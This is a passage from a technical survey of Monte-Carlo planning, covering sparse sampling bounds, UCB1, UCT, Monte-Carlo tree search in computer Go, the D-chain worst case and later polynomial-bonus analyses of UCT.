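At ε = 0.1, moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies 2H³ by about 3,800 and 2^H by about 10^194.

An algorithm can also be polynomial in the horizon without being polynomial in 1/ε. In optimal stopping, the only decision at each step is whether to stop and collect the current reward or to continue. *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Optimal Stopping with Fixed Accuracy* presents a method that takes time T^O(1/ε) for a problem of T steps. This is polynomial in T for any fixed ε, but the exponent grows as ε shrinks. The hidden-leaf tree can't arise in optimal stopping because there is only one way to continue, so the number of action sequences doesn't grow exponentially with T.

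### The question left open in 1999

Kearns and colleagues had a lower bound that grew as a power of 1/ε and an algorithm whose running time grew faster than any power of 1/ε. They called closing this gap an important open problem and suggested that either a planner polynomial in 1/ε or a stronger lower bound could close it. Twenty years later, Grill and colleagues still knew of no algorithm with a polynomial guarantee for every MDP.

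In *Nonlinear Monte Carlo methods with polynomial runtime for Bellman equations*, Beck, Jentzen and colleagues (2023) found a method that estimates the q* values of a state to within ε in every MDP with finitely many actions and bounded rewards. It uses at most c·ε^(−c) computation, where the constant c depends on A and γ but not on the number of states.

Sparse sampling is expensive because every sampled state requires an accurate value. Beck and colleagues instead split the value into a rough part and a series of corrections. Let v₀ = 0, v₁, v₂ and so on be the results of value iteration. The n-step action value is then

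q_n(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ E[v_l(s′) − v_(l−1)(s′)], with the sum running over l from 1 to n − 1

where E is the average over random next states s′. All the terms v_l cancel except the last, so this is the ordinary recursion written differently. But the separate averages are easier to estimate, because the difference between v_l and v_(l−1) is at most γ^(l−1). At γ = 0.9 the eleventh correction is at most 0.35, while values can reach 10. The number of samples an average needs grows with the square of this range, so the correction needs about 800 times fewer samples for the same precision.

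The planner draws M^(n−l) next states for correction l. It draws the most for l = 1, which requires only immediate rewards, and the fewest, M, for l = n − 1, where each sampled state starts a large recursion. The values v_l are also unknown, so the planner estimates them in the same way with fresh samples.

With n levels of corrections, the computation grows as (3M)^n, and the error shrinks as α^n for some α below 1. The number M must be large enough for the given A and γ (more than 1,369 for two actions and γ = 0.9), but it doesn't depend on ε. Since n only has to grow with ln(1/ε), the computation grows as a power of 1/ε with exponent ln(3M)/ln(1/α). Sparse sampling, by contrast, also needs more samples per node as ε falls.

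For two actions, the best choice of M in their bound gives an exponent of about 137 at γ = 0.9 and 1,955 at γ = 0.99. In the sparse sampling example, where γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, an ε-optimal policy requires estimates with a typical error of at most 0.05. With M = 80,000 and 63 levels of corrections, this takes about 10^339 calls, compared with 10^872 for sparse sampling, and both are far too many to be practical.

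Beck and colleagues warn that c can become arbitrarily large as γ approaches 1. The hidden-leaf example shows that no planner can avoid this, since the exponent can't be lower than ln A/ln(1/γ). So the answer to the 1999 question is yes for every fixed γ and A, but planning time is still exponential in H. The best possible exponent is unknown. For two actions, the two results place it between 6.6 and 137 at γ = 0.9, and between 69 and 1,955 at γ = 0.99.

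The bound also depends on the number of actions. Meunier, Reisinger and Zhang (2025) point out in *Efficient Learning for Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes via Multilevel Monte Carlo* that it becomes infinite when the actions form a continuum. Some further assumption is necessary even for a tree with a single level, because if only one of infinitely many actions gives a reward, no finite number of simulator calls is sure to find it. Meunier and colleagues avoid the problem by adding to the objective an entropy bonus that rewards random choices.

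### What the proof relies on

The lower bound applies to planners that must work in every MDP. A particular MDP may lack one of the properties that make the hidden leaf hard to find.

In the tree, no two paths lead to the same state. If the order of actions made no difference, a state would depend only on how often the process had taken each action. With two actions and 43 levels, there would be only 990 states, and a planner that merges copies of the same state could try both actions in each with 1,980 simulator calls.

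The rewards before the leaf also don't show which branch leads to it. If each step towards the leaf earned a small reward and every other step earned nothing, two calls at each of 43 nodes would be enough to find it. Planners that expand only promising branches can use much less informative rewards, because they drop a branch once the rewards seen so far rule it out. In the hidden-leaf tree they can't rule out any branch before they reach its leaves, so the effective branching factor κ is A. Problems that need only a few steps of look-ahead are easier still, because the planner never has to search to the full depth.

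Knowing the values would also help, since a planner that knew v* for every state it was shown would need only two simulator calls per decision. Even rough estimates shorten the search. If they are never off by more than 1, a planner can recognise the right branch 15 steps above the leaf, where the true value exceeds 2. It must still search 28 levels without guidance, and the lowest of these has 2^28, or about 270 million, nodes. Later planners get this knowledge from state features or learned value functions.

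The proof compares the planner with the best of all possible policies. Kearns and colleagues mention separate work on coming close to only the best policy in a restricted class, such as policies with limited memory. If the class isn't too complex, the time needed again doesn't depend on the number of states. In the 43-level tree, comparing 1,000 given policies takes one simulated run of 44 calls per policy, but most likely none of them reaches the hidden leaf.

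## 2005 and 2006: UCT

Sparse sampling makes as many simulator calls for a bad action as for the best one. A planner that could drop half of the actions at each of H levels would make 2^H times fewer calls. In the worked example with two actions and 79 levels, that is a factor of 6 × 10^23, but it only reduces 10^872 calls to about 10^848. Choosing which actions to drop is difficult because judging them requires the same noisy samples that dropping them is meant to save. Between 2002 and 2006, several researchers borrowed a method for making this choice from the theory of bandit problems.

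### The bandit problem and UCB1

In a bandit problem, a gambler faces A slot machines. Each machine pays random amounts between 0 and 1, with a mean the gambler doesn't know. Always playing the machine with the best average so far risks missing a better one that started badly, but every play of a poor machine costs money. Regret measures this cost. If machine a has mean μ_a, the best machine has mean μ*, and the gambler plays machine a n_a times in n plays, the regret is the expected value of

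Σ (μ* − μ_a) n_a, with the sum running over all machines

Playing all machines equally often makes the regret grow in proportion to n. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that for many kinds of payoff no strategy can do better than logarithmic growth.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, showed that a very simple rule achieves logarithmic growth for any payoffs between 0 and 1. Their rule, UCB1, plays every machine once and after that always picks the machine with the highest score

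average payoff + √(2 ln n / n_a)

The second term is a bonus for having been tried rarely. It shrinks each time the gambler plays the machine and grows slowly while the gambler plays others. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average of n_a draws falls short of its mean by more than the bonus is at most

exp(−2 × (2 ln n / n_a) × n_a) = n^(−4)

so a machine's score is almost never below its true mean.

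Suppose UCB1 picks a machine whose mean is Δ below the best mean, μ*. The best machine's score is almost certainly at least μ*, and the chosen machine's score is almost certainly at most its mean plus twice its bonus. The bonus must therefore be at least Δ/2, which is impossible once the gambler has played the machine more than 8 ln n/Δ² times. Rare misleading averages add at most 1 + π²/3, or about 4.3, expected plays.

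For two machines with means 0.9 and 0.6, the bound allows about 1,028 plays of the worse machine in 100,000, for a total regret of about 308. Playing both equally often would give a regret of 15,000. The bound is not tight. Auer and colleagues found that a variant whose bonus also depends on the observed variance did substantially better in nearly all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

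A planner can use UCB1 by treating the actions in a state as the machines and sampled estimates of the actions' values as the payoffs. The average of all n payoffs then falls short of the best action's mean by the regret divided by n, which is of order ln(n)/n. In the two-machine example, this gap is at most 0.003 after 100,000 plays. The planner can therefore estimate a state's value by averaging all the payoffs sampled there, including those from bad actions, without taking a maximum.

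### Adaptive sampling, one subtree at a time

Chang, Fu and Marcus (2002) built a planner on this idea in a technical report. The journal version, *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Solving Markov Decision Processes* (2005), added Jiaqiao Hu as an author. The planner draws N next states at each state it visits. It tries every action once, then uses UCB1 to choose the action for each remaining draw. It estimates each next state's value by calling itself from that state with one fewer step to go, and it returns the average of the N results.

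Each recursive call starts over with new random draws, so repeated samples of an action have the same mean, as UCB1 requires. UCB1's regret bound therefore applies directly at every level, and for a fixed horizon the estimate at the root has a bias of order ln(N)/N.

The number of calls is still exponential in the horizon, because UCB1 changes which actions the planner samples but not how many samples it takes. Chang and colleagues give a worst-case running time of order (AN)^H. Since N counts the draws for all actions together, the planner samples about N^H states, as many as sparse sampling does when N = Am. With only 100 draws per state and ten levels, this is about 10^20 states.

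The planner also keeps no record of which actions did well in a state, so if that state comes up again, it starts from scratch. And because it completes one subtree before starting the next, it can't give even a rough answer at the root until it has searched a full subtree below every action.

### Coulom's tree search for Go

Rémi Coulom needed a search that could stop at any moment, because a Go program plays against the clock. Go programmers also lacked a good formula for judging an unfinished position. One substitute was Monte-Carlo evaluation, which plays many random games from a position to the end and averages the results. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Coulom (2006) combined Monte-Carlo evaluation with a tree that grows one simulated game at a time.

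Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, keeps only the nodes near the root in memory. It starts with the root and adds a node whenever a game passes through a position that an earlier game has already visited. In positions with few visits, it picks moves at random with some simple heuristics. Once a position has had as many visits as the board has points (81 on a 9×9 board), it favours moves that have done well. If the best move has estimated value μ₀ and variance σ₀², it chooses move i with probability proportional to

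exp(−2.4 (μ₀ − μ_i) / √(2(σ₀² + σ_i²))) + ε_i

where the small term ε_i ensures that no move ever drops out completely. The first term approximates the probability that move i is really better than the current favourite.

Coulom considered bandit rules but thought they fit tree search imperfectly. These rules assume that a move's payoffs keep the same distribution, but a move that looks bad at first can improve when the search finds a strong follow-up. They are also designed to avoid bad moves during the search, although simulating a bad move does no harm if the program finally plays a good one.

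Averaging also has a drawback, which Coulom measured on 1,500 positions from games that Crazy Stone played against itself. The table gives the mean error, in points of the final Go score, of three ways of valuing a position. The mixture is a hand-tuned formula that moves from the average towards the value of the most-searched move as the number of simulations grows.

| Simulations | Average of all games | Value of the best move | Mixture |
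|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.32 | +37.00 | −1.43 |
| 4,096 | −1.55 | +3.33 | +0.69 |
| 262,144 | −0.58 | +0.25 | −0.02 |

The average is too low because it includes games with bad moves, and the maximum is too high because the move with the best result after a few games usually got it by luck. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the mixture, since the reference value for each position came from a search that used the mixture with twice as many simulations. But it clearly shows that taking the maximum too early is much worse than averaging.

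### The UCT procedure

UCT, short for "UCB applied to trees", combines the bandit rule with a tree that stores statistics. In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006) aimed for a planner that makes few errors if stopped early and finds the best action given enough time. UCT simulates complete episodes from the current state, and a separate copy of UCB1 picks the next action at each node.

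In the pseudocode, N(s,d) counts the visits to state s at depth d, n(s,d,a) counts the times action a was chosen there, and q(s,d,a) is the average payoff that followed. All three start at 0. The constant c scales the bonus to the range of the payoffs.

```
plan(s_0):
    repeat until time runs out:
        episode(s_0, 0)
    return the action a with the highest q(s_0, 0, a)

episode(s, d):
    if s is terminal or d = H, return 0
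    if some action is untried at (s, d), let a be that action
    otherwise let a be the action with the highest
        q(s, d, a) + c × sqrt(2 ln N(s, d) / n(s, d, a))
    call the simulator at (s, a) to get a reward r and next state s'
    x = r + γ × episode(s', d + 1)
    add 1 to N(s, d) and to n(s, d, a)
    move q(s, d, a) towards x by (x − q(s, d, a)) / n(s, d, a)
    return x
```

An episode takes at most H simulator calls and immediately updates every average along its path, including the one at the root. The planner of Chang and colleagues has to finish a whole subtree before it can update the root's average. Unlike Crazy Stone, UCT picks actions by a fixed score instead of at random. It also backs up the plain average, which Coulom had called "simple but very inefficient". These choices let Kocsis and Szepesvári use the theory of UCB1.

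Because UCT stores statistics by state and depth, it also merges copies of a state at the same depth, as sparse sampling with merging does. But UCT only learns at states it revisits. If every simulator call produces a new state, as when the next state is a random real number, UCB1 has no earlier statistics to use below the root. Kocsis and Szepesvári point out that the search then degenerates to sampling without selection.

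Practical programs usually store only part of each episode. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) describes the usual scheme in four phases. The program descends through the stored tree using the UCB1 scores, plays the rest of the game with a fixed random policy (a rollout), updates the averages along the path, and adds the first new state of the rollout to the tree. This broader family of methods is called Monte-Carlo tree search.

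### Eight episodes by hand

An example is a deterministic tree with two decisions, left or right, and a reward only at the end. The reward is undiscounted, and c = 1 because no reward exceeds 1.

| First action | Then left | Then right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Right is the best first action, with q* = 0.9 against 0.5 for left. The next table traces eight episodes in which UCT tries left first when both actions are untried. Each entry gives the average plus the bonus before the episode, with the number of earlier tries in brackets. The "second node" is the one the episode reaches after its first action.

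| Episode | Root, left | Root, right | Second node, left | Second node, right | Path | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untried | untried | untried | untried | left, left | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.500 + 0 (1) | untried | untried | untried | right, left | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.500 + 1.177 (1) | 0.100 + 1.177 (1) | 0.500 + 0 (1) | untried | left, right | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.450 + 1.048 (2) | 0.100 + 1.482 (1) | 0.100 + 0 (1) | untried | right, right | 0.9 |
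| 5 | 0.450 + 1.177 (2) | 0.500 + 1.177 (2) | 0.100 + 1.177 (1) | 0.900 + 1.177 (1) | right, right | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.450 + 1.269 (2) | 0.633 + 1.036 (3) | 0.500 + 1.177 (1) | 0.400 + 1.177 (1) | left, left | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.467 + 1.093 (3) | 0.633 + 1.093 (3) | 0.100 + 1.482 (1) | 0.900 + 1.048 (2) | right, right | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.467 + 1.139 (3) | 0.700 + 0.986 (4) | 0.100 + 1.665 (1) | 0.900 + 0.961 (3) | right, right | 0.9 |

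Right looks bad after its first try, which happened to end in the worst leaf. By the fourth episode, its bonus has grown enough to outweigh its lower average, and the second try reaches the reward of 0.9. After eight episodes, UCT has gone left three times, with an average of 0.467, and right five times, with an average of 0.740. If time ran out now, it would correctly choose right.

The averages are still well below the true values. The mean payoff over all eight episodes is 0.64, while the value of the root is 0.9. A ninth episode would make the estimate for right worse. It would go right at the root, where the scores are 1.652 for right and 1.644 for left, and then left at the second node, where the bonus for the less-tried action now outweighs its lower average. The payoff of 0.1 would bring the average for right back down to 0.633.

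UCT has no advantage on a tree this small. The eight episodes take 16 simulator calls, while the full look-ahead tree gives the exact answer with six. Selection can save work only when the tree is too large to search completely and the early payoffs under an action help predict the value of its best continuation.

### Why payoffs drift, and what the theorem says

The bound for UCB1 assumes that each machine has a fixed mean. But in the trace, the average payoff of right climbs from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.633, 0.7 and 0.74, although the process has not changed. The payoff depends on UCT's choices at the second node, which change as UCT learns. In a deeper tree, this happens at every node above the lowest level of decisions.

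Kocsis and Szepesvári dealt with the drift by working upwards from the leaves. At the last decision the payoffs have fixed means, so UCB1's usual bound holds, and the node's average approaches the value of the best action with an error of order ln(n)/n. One level up, the payoffs drift, but by less and less. They showed that UCB1 still tries a bad action only about ln(n) times if the drift shrinks to zero and the average payoffs stay close to their means. With the standard bonus, the bound's leading term rises from 8 ln n/Δ² to 32 ln n/Δ², and an extra term covers the time before the drift becomes small. They then argued that the node's own average meets the same conditions, so the proof can be repeated at the next level.

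Their main theorem covers processes of H steps with A actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The bonus is H times as large as in UCB1 because payoffs can reach H. After n episodes, the average payoff at the root has a bias of order ln(n)/n, and the probability that UCT recommends a wrong action falls to zero at a polynomial rate. The 2006 paper only sketches the proof, and later work found a gap in it.

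"Polynomial" here describes how the failure probability falls with the number of episodes, not how planning time grows with the horizon. The guaranteed rate is also extremely slow. The bound on the failure probability falls as n^(−p), with

p = (ρ/2)(Δ/36)²

where Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and another one, after scaling payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and ρ is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. For Δ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, halving the bound requires 2^259,200 times as many episodes.

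For discounted processes, Kocsis and Szepesvári propose cutting episodes off at the effective horizon. They say that the number of episodes sufficient to find an ε-optimal action is then similar to the bound for sparse sampling. So even if their analysis is correct, it did not show that UCT needs fewer simulator calls in the worst case. The evidence that UCT does better on some problems came from experiments.

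### Random game trees

The first experiments used P-games, which are artificial two-player games with random values on the moves. Moves by one player, MAX, have values between 0 and 127, and moves by the other, MIN, have values between −127 and 0. MAX wins if the sum of the values along the path is positive, and MIN wins if it is negative. The players see only the final result, not the values of individual moves. At MIN's nodes, UCT favors low payoffs instead of high ones.

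Kocsis and Szepesvári compared UCT with alpha-beta search, uniform Monte-Carlo sampling, and a version of uniform sampling that backs up the best value instead of the average. Alpha-beta search, the standard method for chess, skips branches that cannot affect the result. They measured how often each method chose a wrong move if stopped after a given number of iterations. Some of the test trees had two moves per position and 20 levels, and others had eight moves per position and eight levels. Each data point averages 200 runs on each of 200 trees.

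UCT converged to the correct move after about as many episodes as alpha-beta needed leaf evaluations, and sometimes sooner if a small failure rate was acceptable. Uniform sampling levelled off at a significant failure rate, because averaging over all replies gives the wrong value for a move that has one strong reply. Backing up the best value instead of the average did even worse within the budget, although it would eventually find the correct move. This agrees with Coulom's measurements, in which the maximum of a few noisy estimates was far too high.

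A second experiment varied the branching factor B and the depth D of the trees. Depth ranged from 4 to 20 with B = 2, and the branching factor ranged from 2 to 8 with D = 8. The number of episodes UCT needed grew roughly as B^(D/2), again like alpha-beta. For B = 2 and D = 20, that is on the order of 1,000 episodes in a tree with about a million leaves.

B^(D/2) is still exponential in the depth, since it equals (√B)^D. If this rate carried over to planning with two actions, a horizon of 44 would take on the order of 2^22, or about four million, episodes, which is practical. A horizon of 688 would take 2^344, or about 3.6 × 10^103. The rate was observed on random trees and is not a general bound. It comes from a modified UCT whose bonus shrinks faster at deeper nodes, a change made because values converge faster in deterministic problems.

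### The sailing problem

The second test problem has random transitions because the wind changes as a sailing boat crosses a grid. The aim is to minimize the total cost of the crossing. In each state the boat can move in seven directions, all except directly into the wind, and each move costs between 1 and 8.6 depending on the wind. A state consists of the boat's position, one of eight wind directions and one of three values for the tack, which makes 24 states per grid cell.

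Kocsis and Szepesvári compared UCT with two earlier planners, ARTDP and PG-ID. ARTDP is an adaptive version of the real-time dynamic programming of Barto, Bradtke and Singh. PG-ID is by Laurent Péret and Frédérick Garcia. Like UCT, it simulates episodes and samples actions selectively. Kocsis and Szepesvári gave all three planners rough values for the states where they stopped searching, made by randomly changing the optimal values by up to 10 per cent. They then counted the simulator calls each planner needed to bring its average loss per decision below 0.1, measured over 1,000 random states, on grids from 2×2 to 40×40.

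UCT needed significantly fewer calls than the other two, so it could solve much larger problems. They also tried replacing UCB1 with a rule similar in form to Coulom's, which samples actions at random in proportion to an exponential of their value. This rule did significantly worse on their test problems.

But the sailing problem is small by the standards of online planning. The 40×40 grid has only 38,400 states, and Kocsis and Szepesvári computed the exact optimal values by value iteration to set up the test. The planner also had leaf values accurate to within 10 per cent, so it did not have to find a distant reward without guidance, as it must in the hidden-leaf tree. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since voyages have no fixed maximum length and UCT ended each episode at random. The bonus multiplier of 10 was a heuristic choice.

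### Go programs up to 2012

Computer Go soon provided a much larger test. Crazy Stone won a 9×9 tournament on the KGS Go server in 2006, although Coulom thought luck had probably played a large part in the six-round contest. In 100-game matches, it beat the Monte-Carlo program Indigo 61 per cent of the time but won only 25 to 36 per cent of its games against GNU Go, a conventional program, doing better when it had more time. It then won the gold medal for 9×9 Go at the 11th Computer Olympiad. By 2007, Coulom's slides *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* described a search that applied an upper confidence bound at every position with enough visits.

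MoGo was the first Go program to use UCT, according to Wang and Gelly in *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*. It entered its first tournaments in July 2006 with a rating of 1650 on a server for 9×9 programs. By early August it was the best program there, rated 1920, as Gelly, Wang and colleagues (2006) report in *MoGo*. In 2007 it beat a professional, Guo Juan, in a fast 9×9 game. In 2009 another program, Fuego, beat the top professional Zhou Junxun, also at 9×9.

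On the full 19×19 board, the best programs before Monte-Carlo tree search were ranked 6 kyu on KGS, an intermediate amateur level. A few years later, Zen was ranked 4 dan, among the top 5 per cent of about 30,000 ranked players. One rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places before the game, so the programs had improved by about nine stones. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) lists Zen's wins against the professional Masaki Takemiya in March 2012, with handicaps of five and four stones. Without a handicap, the best professionals remained stronger than the programs until AlphaGo.

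The method spread well beyond Go. In *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012) counted almost 250 publications in five years, on subjects from other board games to scheduling.

It is less clear how much of this success came from UCB1. In MoGo, the best setting for the exploration constant was zero, so the program always chose the move with the highest estimated value. This worked because MoGo used RAVE, a technique that also counts a move's results in simulations where a player makes it later in the game. A move that the search rarely tries now may still appear later in many simulations, so its estimate keeps improving without an exploration bonus. The estimates can mislead when the timing of a move matters, but in Go they helped far more often than they hurt.

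Couëtoux and colleagues considered the bandit rule less important for large problems than the rollout policy and the Go knowledge that steers the tree towards plausible moves. In 2012, Gelly and colleagues, including Kocsis and Szepesvári, gave one reason why the 2006 theorem has little bearing on Go programs. A Go position offers about 200 moves and a game lasts about 300 turns, so the search visits the vast majority of positions in its tree only a few times, but UCT's guarantees apply in the limit of many visits. With few visits, UCT works best when the average result of a shallow search resembles the result of a deeper one.

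## 2007 to 2026: UCT's worst case and its repaired analysis

According to Kocsis and Szepesvári's 2006 theorem, the average payoff at UCT's root comes within about ln(n)/n of the optimal value after n episodes. The theorem leaves open how large n must be before this rate holds. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a deterministic tree on which UCT needs far more episodes to find the best leaf than the tree has leaves. The theorem's proof also had a gap, and closing it later required a different exploration bonus.

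### The D-chain

In the tree of Coquelin and Munos, now known as the D-chain, the planner chooses at each of D steps whether to continue or exit. Exiting at the first step earns 1 − 1/D, exiting at the second earns 1 − 2/D, and so on down to 0 at the last step. Continuing all D times earns 1. With D = 4, exiting earns 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0, depending on the step. Each step towards the goal leads to a worse exit, and the planner finds out that continuing was right only at the last step.

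Each exit leads to a full subtree whose leaves all give the same reward, so the tree has 2^D leaves. If each exit instead ended the episode immediately, a planner that knew the rewards were fixed could rule out each exit after one visit and would find the goal within D + 1 episodes.

Let m(d) be the number of episodes that have passed through the node reached by continuing d times, counted just before the episode that first reaches the goal. In that episode UCT has to continue at every node, including the one at depth d − 1. The exit there has an average payoff of 1 − d/D. Every earlier episode that continued ended at a later exit, so the average for continuing is at most 1 − (d+1)/D. The bonus for continuing must make up the difference of at least 1/D:

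√(2 ln m(d−1) / m(d)) ≥ 1/D

which rearranges to

m(d−1) ≥ exp(m(d)/(2D²))

A node's parent therefore needs exponentially more visits than the node itself, and this repeats at every level up to the root. Coquelin and Munos also tried a bonus that grows faster, √(√t/s), where t is the number of visits to the node and s the number of times UCT has tried the action there. The same argument then gives

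m(d−1) ≥ (m(d)/D²)²

so the number of episodes still grows doubly exponentially with D.

UCT's bonus is meant to cover the error from averaging random payoffs. On the D-chain, the payoffs are deterministic, and the averages are too low because UCT took the wrong exits further down. The average plus the bonus can therefore lie well below the node's true value of 1. Coquelin and Munos called UCT "too optimistic" for this reason, meaning that it relies on its early averages and explores too little.

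### The corrected bound, and AlphaZero's rule

The original proof had an error in how it combined the levels. It started from m(D−1) = 2 and concluded that the square-root bonus needs at least 10^156,837 episodes at D = 20. But (2/20²)² is 0.000025, so the recursion shrinks at the first step, and it only starts to grow once m(d) exceeds D⁴. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, closed this gap for rewards between 0 and 1. Continuing has the lower average, so UCT chooses it only if it has the larger bonus, which means that UCT has tried it no more often than the exit. It follows that

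m(d−1) ≥ 2m(d)

Doubling carries the count up from the bottom of the chain until it is large enough for the other recursion to take over.

For the square-root bonus at D = 32, the count starts at m(31) = 1 and doubles with each level toward the root, reaching 2^21 at depth 10. From there, each level squares the count and divides it by D⁴ = 2^20, which gives 2^22, 2^24, 2^28, 2^36 and so on, up to 2^1,044 at the root. At D = 20, the corrected bound is only 2^19, half the number of leaves.

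UCT's own bonus leads to much larger visit counts. At D = 16, doubling takes the count to 8,192 at depth 2. The next level up needs exp(8,192/512) = exp(16), or about 8.9 million visits, and the root needs exp(8.9 million/512), or about 10^7,537.

Orseau and Munos extended the argument to the selection rule of AlphaGo and its successors, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. In these programs a neural network gives each action a prior probability. If the prior is uniform and the values are plain averages of rewards, the rule picks the action with the highest

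average payoff + c√t/(s+1)

for a constant c. On the D-chain this gives m(d−1) ≥ (m(d)/(cD))², which starts to grow sooner than the recursion for the square-root bonus. The table shows how many episodes each rule needs at the very least before it first reaches the goal, with c = 1 for AlphaZero's rule.

| D | Leaves | Square-root bonus | AlphaZero's rule | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2^16 | 2^15 | 2^136 | 10^7,537 |
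| 24 | 2^24 | 2^31 | 2^15,001 | 9 nested exponentials |
| 32 | 2^32 | 2^1,044 | 2^2,097,162 | 16 nested exponentials |

The result does not cover a trained network, whose prior may favour continuing and whose value estimates may recognise the goal from a distance.

A planner that always takes the first exit loses only 1/D, or about 3 per cent at D = 32. But if all the exit rewards are halved and the goal reward stays at 1, exiting loses more than half of the achievable reward. The gap between neighbouring exits shrinks to 1/(2D), and the square-root bonus still needs at least 2^88 episodes at D = 32.

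Unlike UCT, breadth-first search ignores the D-chain's misleading rewards, and it needs only about 2^D steps. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) presents a planner that uses intermediate rewards as clues and still needs at most (D+1)2^D steps on the D-chain, or about 1.4 × 10^11 at D = 32.

### The gap in the 2006 proof

Kocsis and Szepesvári's level-by-level proof requires each node's average payoff to stay close to its mean. They treated the probability of a large deviation as falling exponentially, as in Hoeffding's inequality. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) showed where this argument fails. A lemma in the original proof requires a form of independence that the payoffs lack, because each choice in a subtree depends on what happened there before.

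The exponential bound is probably false as well as unproved. In 2009 Jean-Yves Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári showed that even in an ordinary bandit problem, the probability that UCB1's regret is far from its mean falls only polynomially with the number of plays. Suppose one machine always pays 0.6, and a better one pays 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. If the better machine pays 0 on its first s plays, its score is just the bonus √(2 ln n/s). UCB1 won't play it again until this bonus exceeds 0.6, which takes at least e^(0.18s) plays in total. For s = 50, that is about 8,100 plays. A streak of s zeros has probability 0.1^s, so the chance that UCB1 is still not playing the better machine after n plays falls no faster than n^(−12.8). Antoine Salomon and Audibert later proved that no strategy can achieve exponential concentration unless it knows the number of plays in advance.

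UCT gets stuck on the D-chain in the same way, even though the D-chain has no unlucky streaks. Once an action looks bad, UCT takes exponentially long to return to it because its exploration bonus is logarithmic.

### A polynomial bonus

Shah and colleagues built their proof on a weaker inequality that does survive from one level to the next. For some constants β and ξ, they assume that the average of an action's first n payoffs is too high by more than z/√n with probability at most β/z^ξ, and likewise too low. They then replace the logarithmic bonus with

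β^(1/ξ) × t^(1/4) / s^(1/2)

where t again counts visits to the node and s counts tries of the action. With this bonus, the node's own average satisfies the same kind of inequality with new constants, and the proof can move up a level.

Their theorem applies to MDPs with deterministic transitions and random rewards. The planner searches to a fixed depth H and uses a given estimate of the value function at the leaves. If that estimate is off by at most ε₀, then after n episodes the expected average at the root is within

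γ^H ε₀ + C/√n

of v*, for some constant C. The first term is the leaf error after discounting, and more episodes can't reduce it. The second term halves whenever the number of episodes quadruples. This is slower than the ln(n)/n that Kocsis and Szepesvári had announced. Shah and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, also uses a bonus with a power of t instead of a logarithm.

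### A good rate with an enormous constant

Because t^(1/4)/s^(1/2) equals √(√t/s), the new bonus differs only in its constant factor from the one with which the search takes 2^1,044 episodes to find the goal of the 32-level D-chain.

The two results are compatible because C may depend on the depth of the tree. Until the planner finds the goal, its average is at most 1 − 1/32, so the error is at least 1/32. For C/√n to bound this error after 2^1,044 episodes, C must be at least 2^522/32 = 2^517, or about 4 × 10^155. For a fixed depth, C is still a constant, and the error eventually shrinks as 1/√n. Planning time would be polynomial in the horizon only if C grew no faster than polynomially with depth.

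The factor β^(1/ξ) in front of the bonus does not solve the problem, because it grows extremely fast itself. The proof computes the constants for each level from those of the level below. If b is the factor at one level, the formulas of Shah and colleagues give at least about

(8A/Δ²) × b⁶

at the next level up, leaving discounting aside. Here payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and the second best. With two actions and Δ = 0.1, a factor of 1 at the bottom becomes 1,600 one level up, 2.7 × 10^22 two levels up and about 10^138 three levels up. With a bonus this large, the planner tries all actions almost equally often for an extremely long time. A more careful proof could probably reduce these constants, but the D-chain shows that a small factor isn't safe either.

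In 2007, Coquelin and Munos had proposed a bonus that increases more moderately with depth. Its main term grows by a factor of about 2.41 for each level that remains below the node, which makes it a true upper confidence bound. With high probability, the cumulative regret after n episodes is at most of order 2.41^D × √n, up to logarithms. On the 32-level D-chain, the bound on the average regret per episode drops below 1/32 after about 3 × 10^30 episodes, which is far fewer than 2^1,044 but still about 10^21 times the number of leaves. The planner also fails to benefit from easy problems. If one branch at the root contained only zeros and the other only ones, it would still sample both almost equally for a time exponential in D.

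Their second remedy, Flat-UCB, computes UCB scores only at the leaves and gives every other node the highest score among its children. Its regret stays below a constant of order 2^D/Δ, up to logarithmic factors, however long it runs. Later optimistic planners also pass upper bounds up the tree by taking maxima.

### Random transitions and other extensions

Shah and colleagues only outlined how to extend their proof to random transitions. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, worked out the bandit step for actions that lead to several next states with fixed probabilities. They split each decision into a transition phase and a selection phase. In the transition phase, an action's average is the average of its next states' averages, weighted by how often each state has occurred. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how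 far these weights are from the true probabilities, so the action's average satisfies the inequality that Shah and colleagues' proof requires. The selection phase is then the same as in the deterministic case, except that the constants also depend on how many next states each action has.

Cömer and colleagues tested the planner on FrozenLake, a small grid world with random slips. At a state next to the goal, both the average error and its spread over ten runs shrank as the number of episodes grew. They suggest that anyone who can estimate Δ could calculate how many episodes guarantee an ε-optimal answer. But the constants grow so fast with depth that this number would be far too large for all but the shallowest trees.

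Several planners combine a polynomial bonus with a different way of backing up values. If a node has n visits and action a has n_a of them, with an average payoff of q_a, its power mean is

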